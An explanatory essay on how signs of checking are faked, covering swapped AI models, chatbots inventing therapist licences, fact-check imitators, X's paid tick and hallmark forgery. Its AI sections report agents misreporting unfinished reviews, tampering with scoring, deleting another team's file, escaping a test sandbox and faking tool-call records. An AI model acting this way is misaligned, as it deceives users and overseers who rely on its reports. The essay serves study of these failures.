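Someone who downloads a model also has to get it from the right account. A card on Hugging Face is a text file, and an impostor can copy it into a repository under an account name that differs from the real developer's by a letter or a hyphen. The copied card accurately describes the real model, so reading it carefully won't expose the fake. Following a link from the developer's own website is a more reliable way to find the real repository.

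Even a genuine name can pass to a new owner. If a developer deletes its account and the site lets someone else register the same name, software that fetches the model by name will download whatever files the new owner uploads. The new owner could also repost the original model card.

### Which model is answering?

Most customers send requests to a provider, which runs the model on its own computers and charges by the amount of text. The provider can save money by secretly substituting a smaller model, or a compressed copy that stores the model's internal numbers less precisely. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined how well a customer could detect this. They made the substitutions themselves, so their results don't show how many real providers cheat.

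| Method | What the customer does | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| Style classifier | Trains a program to recognise each model's writing | About 98% correct between different models and 80% between sizes of one model, in earlier work; 49% to 52% for compressed copies, where guessing gives 50% |
| Asking | Asks the model what it is | Often gets the model family; under 5% success on size or compression |
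| Comparing samples | Tests whether two sets of answers could come from one model | Detects compression of smaller models less than 20% of the time; no better than chance on a larger one if the provider swaps only a fifth of the answers |
| Benchmarks | Compares exam scores with published ones | Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU and its compressed copy 77.8% |
| Word probabilities | Compares how likely the model finds each next word | The most sensitive, but needs a trusted copy and a provider that reveals the probabilities |

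Compression is hard to detect because a model picks each word partly at random, and compression changes the odds only slightly. Answers also vary between honest providers because they use different hardware and software. Cai and colleagues turned off the randomness and sent 100 questions to several providers, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copy of the model. A test strict enough to catch compression would therefore flag honest providers too.

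A dishonest provider can also try to defeat these checks. Cai and colleagues used a hidden instruction to make other companies' models identify themselves as Meta's Llama, though it occasionally failed with some of them. A provider can recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. It can also withhold the probabilities the model assigns to words, which four of the eleven providers in the study did not offer in March 2025.

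It is less clear how much compression harms the customer. The compressed Llama did about as well as the original on most of the exams and slightly better on GPQA. But similar exam scores don't show that the compressed model refuses the same dangerous requests, and the safety results in the card came from the original.

Newer tests check resellers, which pass a customer's requests on to models run by others. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares a reseller's answers with a fingerprint taken from a service known to run the claimed model. It covers 16 models, including versions of Claude and GPT, and also estimates what share of requests the reseller diverts elsewhere. The customer doesn't need a private copy of the model, but she does need a service she already trusts, so the method doesn't help if she doubts the developer's own service. *Did You Get the Reasoning You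 Paid For?* (2026) addresses the possibility that a provider runs the right model but lets it reason less than the customer paid for.

The service can also get worse by accident. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of bugs that had degraded Claude's answers. According to the passage quoted by Willison, the company's own evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A customer's short test can miss such faults too.

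### What 200 test questions can show

Suppose the hospital manager's billing agent runs on a model whose card gives a 95% refusal rate for requests to see another patient's records. The developer measured that rate on version A. The provider later fine-tunes the model to be more helpful and serves the result, version B, under the same name and with the same card. The manager's staff write 200 such requests, send them to the service and count how many it answers.

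Version A would answer about ten. The count varies by chance, so the staff decide to raise the alarm only if it reaches 16, which would happen about 4% of the time with version A. Their chance of detecting version B depends on how far its refusal rate has fallen.

| Version B's true refusal rate | Chance that the test raises the alarm |
|---|---|
| 95% (no change) | 4% |
| 94% | 15% |
| 92% | 54% |
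| 90% | 86% |
| 85% | More than 99% |

The test will almost certainly detect a version that is three times as likely to hand over records. It will probably miss a drop of one percentage point in the refusal rate, even though that would mean 100 more disclosures a year in a hospital that handles 10,000 such requests.

An alarm can occur even if the provider hasn't swapped the model. The staff's questions may be harder than the developer's, or the developer may have counted a partial answer as a refusal. To tell these explanations apart, the staff would have to put the same questions to a trusted copy of version A, if one exists. That comparison is noisier because both counts vary by chance. If they treated the two sets of answers as separate samples, they would catch a fall from 95% to 90% only about 60% of the time.

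They would also miss anything their questions don't cover. Version B might refuse just as often as version A but get more bills wrong. It might release records only when a request contains an unusual phrase. A fault that appears once in 1,000 requests has an 18% chance of appearing at least once in 200. A provider that recognises the questions can also send them to version A and pass every time.

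Repeating the test each month would catch later changes, but with a 4% false alarm rate, the staff would have roughly a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A contract that names the exact version and requires notice before the provider changes it would be cheaper. The manager would still be relying on the provider's word, unless the provider could back it up with a signature or secure hardware.

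## Can AI systems themselves fake, or be fooled by, signs of checking?

In the cases so far, people at a company wrote the false or misleading claim. An AI system can also produce one without anyone at the company intending it. For example, a chatbot can claim a licence it doesn't hold, and a coding agent can report a test it never ran. AI systems also rely on signs of checking, such as when a buyer asks one to compare vendors, and a false sign made by someone else can mislead them.

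### Chatbots that claimed to hold licences

A professional licence is a sign that a licensing board has checked someone's training. In April 2025, a reporter for the technology news site 404 Media told a chatbot on Instagram, "I'm severely depressed," and asked whether it was a licensed therapist. The bot answered that it was a licensed psychologist with a doctorate, over ten years' experience and certification from the American Board of Professional Psychology. It gave the licence number LP94372 and offered to help the reporter verify it. According to 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists*, the bot had made all of this up. Most of the therapy bots the reporter tried, which users had built with Meta's AI Studio, gave similar answers when pressed.

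This is impersonation, because the board exists but never certified the bot. People can easily check a licence number against a register, but the offer to help check it probably reassures them enough that they don't.

A therapy bot can invent credentials that its creator never wrote. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America (CFA), a consumer group, filed a complaint about therapy bots on Meta's platforms and on Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters. Slashdot's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior', Digital Rights Organizations Say* reports that one bot the CFA tested claimed to have a licence in North Carolina and gave a fake licence number, although its setup instructions told it not to claim a licence. By the time of the complaint, Meta had introduced a scripted reply saying that its bots had no licence, but 404 Media found that bots unrelated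 to therapy also gave this reply if a user mentioned a "licensed therapist".

In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression, offered to book an assessment and replied that judging whether medication could help was "within my remit as a Doctor". The bot claimed to have trained at Imperial College London and to hold Pennsylvania licence number PS306189, but no such medical licence exists. By mid-April users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

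Kentucky had already sued the company in January, mainly over harm to children. Its complaint also alleges that some chatbots labelled themselves psychologists, therapists and doctors and gave minors mental health advice, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). The company has since filed for bankruptcy. In October, 40 attorneys general called for consumer protections in any sale of the business, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

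Pennsylvania law forbids anyone to practise medicine, or offer to, without a licence. The state argues that the company broke this law by letting a character present itself as a licensed doctor. The court would have to decide whether a chatbot's false claim amounts to the company practising medicine.

The California Legislature avoided that question with *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), which extends existing bans on false health care titles to anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system that uses those titles in its advertising or functionality. The bill also forbids any wording that implies a licensed human is giving the advice. Licensing boards can seek injunctions, and each use of a banned term is a separate violation. The new provisions don't mention intent, which matters because the CFA found that a bot can claim a licence against its instructions. But they cover only health care professions,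 so AB 489 would not apply if a billing agent told the hospital manager that it had passed an independent security audit.

### Reports of checks that never happened

An AI system can also make false claims about its own work. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published by the non-profit research lab Transluce in April 2025, found that the OpenAI model often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so in the tests. In one conversation it claimed to have used a MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT. When users challenged these claims, it often made up more details to defend them.

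Today's coding agents can run real tests, but they still make false claims about their work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the record of what the agent had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. They also classified 339 claims from a separate set of cases in which users had challenged the agent and it had admitted the problem. Of those claims, 235 overstated what the work had achieved, and only 21 misstated the outcome of a check.

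Some of these claims resemble the false signs that companies produce. One agent uploaded a fix to a live service and reported that the service was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result belonged to the previous version, which makes the claim a transfer. Another agent tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the real service and told the user that the plug-in should start normally. It froze on the user's next attempt, so the report was an overstatement. A third cut a code checker's output down to its summary lines and announced "All clean", though the summary didn't rule out errors and a later check found one.

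Even a true statement about tests can mislead. In one case from *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, an agent noted while working that it had not changed the code and that the tests didn't cover the missing feature. It then reported "All tests passing", which was true of the three tests, and declared the task ready for release. *DecepEval* labels this case "induced", so it shows that an agent can mislead in this way but not how often agents do.

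*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents misreport a review without any pressure to do so. The researchers gave twelve models five jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service and a decision on whether a payments service was ready to ship. Each model could hold all the files for a job in memory at once. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent saw a single line that appeared nowhere else. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 68% of the 1,140 runs. In 80% of those incomplete reviews, the agent misled the reader by claiming the review was complete or by not mentioning the gap.

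| Model | Read from every file | Incomplete, and admitted it | Incomplete, gap not mentioned | Incomplete, claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two jobs only) | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
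| All twelve models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

Grok rarely made an explicit false claim, but its reports usually didn't mention the files it had skipped. Opus 5's reports always addressed how much it had reviewed, but in more than a third of its runs they falsely claimed a full review.

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had read from every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed the most, 77%, but their readers knew that someone had to look again. Six of the models read more files when ordered to share the work among several agents. When their reviews were still incomplete, however, the agents failed to disclose it in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model.

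These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday work. The researchers chose large, scattered collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. Newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, have since come out.

### What cheating rates measure

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in a test run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. The company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

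An agent can cheat on a task without forging an attestation. Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. That was cheating, but the agent made no false statement about a check. An agent can also follow every rule and then exaggerate what it did. Tampering with the scoring comes closest to forgery because other people may rely on the score. The 0.8% figure for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore does not estimate how often its reports are false.

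An agent's assurance that it kept to the rules is also weak evidence that it did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five models through cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reported that they tried to cheat in between 7.8% of runs (Claude Mythos Preview) and 14.1% (GPT-5.4). When AISI asked the models about what they had done, they didn't consistently acknowledge the cheating and called it wrong less than half the time, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so even a genuine result may not predict how they behave in use.

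### Error, learned habit and deliberate deception

Some false reports are plainly mistakes. One agent in Yang and colleagues' study created four to-do items and reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14, when the right answer was 10. It had nothing obvious to gain from the wrong number. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying intent to deceive, and it thinks some models may have misunderstood what the rules allowed. Transluce suggested a cause of error specific to models like o3, which lose access to their earlier reasoning as a conversation goes on. If a user asks such a model how it reached an answer, it may have no record to consult and make up a plausible explanation.

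The therapy bots were probably role-playing. Someone had set them up as therapists, and the model supplied the qualifications a therapist would have.

Training may also teach models to exaggerate. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. They suggest two ways this could happen. A grader that sees only the final report may score one that claims full success above one that discloses a gap. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always finished them. The reward would then not have distinguished finishing from claiming to finish, and a model could have learned only to make the claim. Smyth and colleagues tested neither explanation.

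OpenAI tried to fix the problem by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that, still misled the reader in 94% of their incomplete reviews. This kind of habit seems hard to train away, though nobody has published results for a GPT-5.6 without the extra training, and that model might have misled readers even more often. The figures also don't show whether the cause is habit or carelessness. Careless agents should sometimes understate their work, but Smyth and colleagues put every complete review in one category, whatever the agent wrote about it.

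There is evidence of deliberate deception too. AISI saw models consider in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then go ahead. The evaluator METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to avoid detection or conceal what it had done. The catalogue covers only known incidents, so it can't show how common such incidents are.

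The clearest case is from July 2026, when a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Some of them expected the scorer to read the transcripts of their actions, so they experimented with tampering. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls (entries that record an agent using a program). This forgery of evidence that an auditor would examine is one reason for interest in signed records of agent actions.

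An agent's report is equally unreliable whichever explanation is right, so someone deciding whether to accept it doesn't need to know which one applies. The difference matters to people designing the checks because comparing reports with the record will catch an agent that miscounts or habitually exaggerates, but an agent that expects the comparison may alter the record.

### AI systems that trust false signs

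If the hospital manager asks an AI assistant to draw up a shortlist of billing agents, the assistant will read the vendors' claims for her and may treat them as true.

In a similar test in 2026, the marketing agency Fractl invented a company with no website, customers or history and put it beside five real competitors in simulated search results. ConsumerAffairs reported that six of nine AI models recommended the invented company in 94% to 100% of runs. Two others recommended it less often or added caveats. Only Claude Fable 5, the newest model in the test, consistently left it out and explained that it couldn't verify the company.

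Fractl sells publicity, so it has an interest in showing that online content sways AI recommendations. Its researchers also gave the fake directly to the models, whereas a real fraudster would first have to get it into the search results. And a recommendation is a weaker statement than "this company passed an audit". Still, a model that will recommend a company without checking that it exists is unlikely to notice that a badge's issuer doesn't exist. The same is true of fact-check labels, which AI systems often read as ordinary text on a page.

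More research exists on AI judges, the models that developers use to score other models' answers. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Chen, Chen and colleagues showed judges two answers, then added invented references to one and counted how often the judges' preference shifted towards it. The references swayed both human and AI judges, to varying degrees. Other systems have learned to vouch for their own output. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier assistant, SALMON, that began to end its answers by calling them helpful or perfect, until its developers added a rule against judging its own performance. More recently, a model in the Qwen-AgentWorld system that had to predict the output of software tools learned to insert assurances of success. The judge's scores rose, but the predictions were no more accurate.

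But confident language doesn't always work. In another experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, a version of GPT-4 judged the replies. Persuasive replies that ignored the question won less than 1% of comparisons, while replies structured to attack the judge did much better.

A judge's instructions also affect how easily it is fooled. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the coding agents' reports and the records of their work, and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It caught 60% of them. They then used the same model to build a detector that split each report into claims, compared each claim with the record and looked for the kinds of exaggeration they had already catalogued. The detector caught 87% and raised fewer false alarms. The hospital manager could likewise tell her assistant to check the issuer and scope of each badge. None of these experiments tested this method on certificates,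 and it needs a record that the vendor didn't write.

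## How are fact-check labels and verification ticks imitated?

A fact-check label gives a named organisation's verdict, such as "false" or "missing context", on a politician's remark, a photograph or a viral post. An imitator can copy the look of a verdict or exploit the reputation of fact-checkers. A verification tick is supposed to show only who runs a social media account, and a genuine account can still post false claims.

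### Who checks the fact-checkers

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) vouches for fact-checking organisations. It is part of the Poynter Institute, an American journalism non-profit. According to the IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, independent assessors check each application against 31 criteria, and an advisory board reviews their assessments for consistency. Applicants must apply the same standard to every claim and may not concentrate on one political side. An organisation with state or political funding can pass only if the assessor finds a clear separation between the funder and the editors.

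The IFCN's *Signatory Benefits* explains that signatories get a badge and a profile page on the network's list. They have to renew every year. Under the IFCN's 2024 procedure, a rejected applicant could appeal or pay $200 for a new assessment by a different assessor. The board could also remove a signatory that broke the code between reviews. The IFCN's *Ferret Fact Service* (2024), the register entry for a British service, gave the date of issue and an expiry date a year later, and recorded whether the organisation showed the badge on its own site.

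The screening doesn't seem to be a formality. In one year the network reviewed 226 applications, 165 of them renewals, and certified 116, according to *As threats grow, fact-checkers double down on standards, IFCN report finds*. Some of the other 110 may have been unfinished rather than refused. At that point, the list had 182 organisations in 57 countries.

The IFCN says its badge means that an organisation "was deemed compliant with the IFCN principles". Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the badge covers how an organisation works and doesn't certify any single verdict. A signatory can get a fact-check wrong, which is why the code requires a corrections policy.

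### The party that became a fact-checker for an evening

As a televised election debate between Boris Johnson and Jeremy Corbyn began on 19 November 2019, the press office of Johnson's Conservative Party renamed its Twitter account "factcheckUK". The account had nearly 76,000 followers, and the press office also changed its picture to a white tick on a purple background, according to Al Jazeera's *Twitter says UK PM's party misled public with 'factcheck' account* (2019). During the debate, the press office used the account to challenge Corbyn's claims. At the end, it announced a "factcheckUK verdict" that Johnson had won and then changed the name back, as PoliticsHome's *Twitter warns Tories after they rebrand official account as 'FactcheckUK'* reported.

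During the debate, Full Fact, a real fact-checking charity, called the change "inappropriate and misleading" and asked people not to mistake the account for an independent service (statement reprinted in Full Fact's *Good morning 20 Nov*, 2019). Twitter threatened "decisive corrective action" if the party did it again. James Cleverly, the party's chairman, replied that the account's handle was still CCHQPress, "so it's clear the nature of the site", according to the BBC's *Election debate*.

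The handle was visible, but the party had changed the name and picture, which readers notice first. It had no reason to do so if it wanted readers to know who was speaking. The account also had Twitter's blue tick, as RTÉ noted. Twitter had granted the tick to a party press office, but for one evening it appeared beside the name of a fact-checker that did not exist. In the terms used for AI badges, the party combined an invented sign (the fact-checker's name) with a transferred one (the tick).

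### A network with a borrowed name

The Global Fact-Checking Network (GFCN) is a more ambitious imitation because it copies the body that vouches for fact-checkers. Russia's state news agency TASS presented it at a Moscow forum on disinformation in November 2024, according to Rosauro (2025), and its website opened on 8 April 2025. Maria Zakharova, the Russian Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, said more than 30 foreign journalists and investigators were members or worked with it (TASS's *Russia-led fact-checking association launches platform to fight fake news*).

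The name differs from the IFCN's by one word. Euronews (2025) thought this was unlikely to be a coincidence and described a clean, plausible website that published pro-Kremlin material. The European Union sanctioned the other founder, the Russian organisation ANO Dialog, in 2023 for spreading disinformation, and the United States sanctioned it in 2024. According to DW, TASS lost its place in the European Alliance of News Agencies in 2022 over doubts about its editorial independence.

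The GFCN and IFCN also differ in membership. The IFCN assesses organisations, while AAP FactCheck found 26 individual "experts" on the GFCN's list in 2025, many of them prominent commentators who side with the Kremlin. According to the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *事實查核,真的假的?*, the GFCN has said it accepts only members in line with Russian values, which would be nearly the opposite of the IFCN's rule on non-partisanship.

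Several of these critics belong to the IFCN, so they have a stake in its standing. In *Imitation or disinformation*, Anastasovska, who writes for a North Macedonian member, calls the GFCN's output propaganda packaged as fact-checking. The IFCN has no monopoly on standards, and a second network could be a good thing. The problem with the GFCN is that TASS, a government's news agency, helped found it, and that government is a party to many of the disputes the network judges. TASS announced its role itself, so readers don't have to take a rival's word for it.

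The same circle has copied real news outlets. *Putin's new plan to undermine fact checking*, published by EDMO, reports that ANO Dialog is under sanctions partly for its role in Doppelganger, a campaign that impersonates respected media to spread false stories. Its operators cloned the websites of newspapers such as Bild and The Guardian, copying their logos and layouts and using slightly different web addresses. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that people behind the campaign had used its models to write comments in five languages, translate and edit articles, and produce headlines. AI made the text easier to produce, but the deception relied on copied logos and similar addresses, which don't require AI.

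### How X emptied its own tick

Nobody forged X's blue tick. The company that issued it stopped doing the check and kept the design.

Twitter introduced the tick in June 2009, after people had impersonated celebrities. Public figures applied for it, and staff confirmed that the account belonged to the person or organisation it named. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and on 9 November it began selling the tick for $7.99 a month, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025). Employees had written a long document beforehand warning how people could abuse the paid tick.

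Impostors appeared at once. An account with a paid tick, posing as the drug company Eli Lilly, announced that insulin was now free, and the real company had to apologise for the confusion. Lilly's shares fell by more than 4% the next day. Other drug companies' shares fell that day too, so the tweet's effect on the price is doubtful, though many people blamed it. Twitter suspended sales of the tick after two days. It resumed sales in December with a few conditions, including a confirmed phone number and an account at least 90 days old. In spring 2023 it began removing the old ticks from people who didn't pay.

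X, as Twitter was renamed that July, told the Commission that people reviewed every application. The Commission calculated from the numbers of staff and applications that a reviewer could have spent at most 53 to 79 seconds on each. Clicking the tick still brought up the words "This account is verified". In a 2023 survey that the Commission cited, more than half of respondents thought the tick still required proof of identity.

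On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Of this, €45 million was for the verification tick, because the Act forbids platforms to design their pages in a way that deceives users. The rest was for X's poor advertising archive and for obstructing researchers. The Commission didn't publish its reasoning, but Republicans on a committee of the US House of Representatives made the full text public, according to *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026).

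X argued that the news had covered the change so heavily that the average user knew about it, and that its help pages explained the tick. Germany's regulator had told the Commission much the same early in the investigation. X also objected that the survey was small, American and taken soon after the change. The Commission answered that the explanation was three clicks away from the posts people were reading, and that most of the press coverage and announcements were in English, while X's EU users may use any of 24 official languages. The survey looks like weak evidence about Europeans in 2025, but X had conceded in its own risk assessment that some users "may mistakenly interpret" the tick as proof of identity, and it had never tested how users understood it.

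X also argued that no law obliges it to verify anyone, and the European Commission accepted this. A platform may sell a tick to anonymous subscribers, as long as it doesn't call them verified without a reliable check. The same distinction would suit vendors of AI agents, who need not commission an audit but shouldn't claim to have had one if they haven't.

X and its parent companies, and Musk separately, took the Commission to court on 16 February 2026 in three cases (heise online, *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*, 2026). X complained of "prosecutorial bias", according to Gript. The case was still before the EU's General Court in late September, when the US Justice Department applied to join on X's side, calling the fine regulatory overreach. The Commission replied that it had plenty of evidence and was ready to defend its decision (Cook and Chan,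 *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

X offered the European Commission remedies for the tick in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says* (2026). In the European Economic Area, X now calls accounts with a tick "Premium" instead of "verified", though its help page adds, "Spoiler: It's business as usual." The Commission had also asked X to explain the tick more prominently and to stop promoting accounts that have it in a misleading way. X still sells subscribers a higher place for their replies. In July the Commission accepted X's plans for the advertising archive and researchers' access, but its *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) doesn't mention the tick. The appeal continues, according to AFP's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026).

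The new word may not help much if people rely on the tick itself. *Renting credibility* (2026), a report by the European consumer organisation BEUC, points out that the tick looks the same as before and that people on X still call its holders "verified users". It also describes accounts with ticks promoting cryptocurrency and dubious investments.

A fee deters some fakers. An expert told the Commission that an $8 fee makes certain kinds of spam more expensive, but that governments running manipulation campaigns would find it trivial. It is also trivial for a swindler who expects to take hundreds of dollars from each victim. As with fake badges on billing agents, only a fee close to the faker's gain would help much, and few honest users would pay that.

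### What a missing label suggests

Labels also affect how people judge stories that have none. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Implied Truth Effect* with American volunteers recruited online. Participants saw true and false political headlines laid out like Facebook posts. One group saw warnings on some of the false headlines, and a control group saw no labels. In the first experiment, 5,271 people judged whether the headlines were accurate. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that had them, but the group that saw warnings found the unmarked false headlines more believable than the control group did.

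In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing, and a new group also saw "TRUE" on some of the true headlines.

| Labels shown | Would share false headlines marked "FALSE" | Would share false headlines with no label |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.8% |
| "FALSE" on some false headlines | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| "FALSE" on some false headlines and "TRUE" on some true ones | 13.7% | 26.9% |

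This reaction can be reasonable. Suppose 30 of the 100 headlines in a feed are false, and a reader believes that fact-checkers catch half of them. She would then expect 15 of the 85 unlabelled headlines to be false, or 18%, so she has reason to trust them more than headlines in a feed with no labels. Her mistake is to overestimate how many false headlines the fact-checkers catch. If they catch only a tenth, 27 of the 97 unlabelled headlines are false, or 28%, which is hardly better than the 30% with no checking.

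Labelling too few false headlines could therefore do net harm. By the table's figures, warnings reduce the total sharing of false headlines only if they cover at least about a third of those headlines. That threshold is rough, because people who see very few warnings would probably read less into their absence. The figures also reflect what participants said they would consider sharing, which may differ from what they would actually share.

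Adding "TRUE" labels removed the effect, presumably because readers then took a headline with no label as unchecked instead of approved. But forgers have much more reason to fake a "TRUE" label than a warning, and the experiments included no forged ones. A partisan fact-checker can exploit the original effect without forging anything, by checking only one side. The factcheckUK account challenged Corbyn's claims, and a viewer who mistook it for a neutral service could easily have concluded that Johnson's claims had passed its checks.

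### Fewer outside checkers, and AI-written notes

Labels from outside fact-checkers have since become less common on the largest platforms. Meta had paid IFCN signatories to check posts since 2016, but in January 2025 it announced that it would end that programme in the United States. It replaced the fact-checkers with notes written by users, a system X already had. Later that year, Google said it would stop showing fact-check summaries in search results.

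On X, volunteers propose a note on a misleading post, and the note appears publicly if enough people who usually disagree rate it helpful. This is a sensible defence against accounts like factcheckUK, since one party's supporters can't publish a note by themselves. But the writers use aliases, so a reader can't look up who did the checking, what they know or who pays them. The IFCN's register provides at least some of that information. Rating a note also doesn't mean repeating the check, so invented references could sway a rater who doesn't open the links, as they swayed the human judges in Chen, Chen and colleagues' experiment.

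Since July 2025, X has also let AI systems propose notes, which people still rate. These systems can cover far more posts than volunteers can, which would ease the shortage of labels if their notes were correct.

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether verdicts from a 2023 version of ChatGPT helped people judge political headlines. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines but was unsure about most of the true ones. On average, its verdicts didn't help people tell true from false, whereas fact-checks by humans did. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly labelled them false, and believed false ones more when its verdict was "unsure". Current models are far more capable, so they should make fewer of these errors. But readers who treat "unsure" as mild approval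 would still do so when a better model was right to give that verdict.

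## What does the history of hallmarking show?

Makers harden silver by mixing it with cheaper metal, and a buyer can't always tell by looking whether a spoon contains too much of the cheaper metal. For more than 700 years, Britain has dealt with this by having an independent body test each piece and stamp the result into the metal. Hallmarks therefore have a much longer record of forgery than social media ticks or AI badges.

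### How a piece of silver gets its marks

The *sponsor*, usually the maker or importer, submits the piece to an *assay office*, a body with legal authority to test precious metal. Sponsors register a mark containing their initials with the office, and either the sponsor or the office stamps it on the piece. The office tests the metal and, if every part is pure enough, adds its own marks. Britain has four assay offices, in London, Birmingham, Sheffield and Edinburgh.

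Business Companion's *Hallmarking*, a guide for traders, lists three compulsory marks. They identify the sponsor, the office that did the test and the purity of the metal in parts per thousand, which is 925 for sterling silver. A buyer therefore learns more from a hallmark than from a badge reading "independently audited", and the hallmark is on the item that the office tested.

The hallmarking system goes back to a statute of 1300, which required the wardens of the goldsmiths' craft to test silver and mark it with a leopard's head, which is still London's mark. The Goldsmiths' Company, which runs the London Assay Office, received its royal charter in 1327. The office's *Antique Silver and the Law* traces the word "hallmark" to the requirement to bring goods to Goldsmiths' Hall.

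In 1478 the London office added a letter that changed every year. Its purpose was to identify the assay master responsible for the test, as Trevor Downes explains in his notes to Foster's *Spurious Marks on English Silver*, though collectors now use it to date silver. The letter was a defence against empty issue because, if a piece turned out to be impure, it showed which official had passed it. It has been optional since 1999.

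The Goldsmiths also limited what a thief could do with a stolen punch. In 1899 one of their officers testified that they destroyed each year's date punch on 28 May in front of the wardens.

### The frauds in the Goldsmiths' accounts

Between 1720 and 1758, silversmiths had to pay a tax of sixpence an ounce on new silver that they sent for marking. Some avoided it by cutting the marks out of a small old piece and soldering them into a large new one. If the metal was good, this cheated only the government. Later forgers used the same trick to pass new silver off as antique.

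The London Assay Office's guide describes this and several other frauds, which fit three of the six kinds of false sign.

| Fraud | How it works | Kind of false sign | What may expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged steel punch | The forger cuts a copy of the office's punch | Impersonation | Small differences from the office's records; unconvincing signs of age |
| Soft punch, about 1730–1750 | The forger presses softened metal into genuine marks and uses it as a stamp | Impersonation | Shallow, blurred marks |
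| Cast | The forger makes a mould of a marked piece and casts copies | Impersonation | Grainy marks, in exactly the same place on every copy |
| Electrotype | The forger builds up a copy by depositing metal in a mould | Impersonation | A grainy surface on the reverse |
| Transposed marks | The forger cuts out genuine marks and sets them into another piece | Transfer | Solder lines; a patch that shows up on an X-ray |
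| Illegal alteration | Someone turns a marked piece into a different object | Later alteration | Stretched marks, or marks in the wrong place for that object |

A cast reproduces a genuine mark, but it is still impersonation because no office tested or marked the copy. Illegal alteration is the most common of these offences on the market. For example, people turn 18th-century tablespoons into more collectable apostle spoons by adding a small figure to the handle.

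The guide has no examples of overstatement, invented signs or empty issue. Hallmarks give purity in parts per thousand, which leaves little room for overstatement. Something close to an invented sign appeared in 2024, when an unapproved assay office opened. Trading Standards, the local council officers who enforce consumer law, gave the office an informal warning, and the office stopped marking, according to the British Hallmarking Council's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024* (2025).

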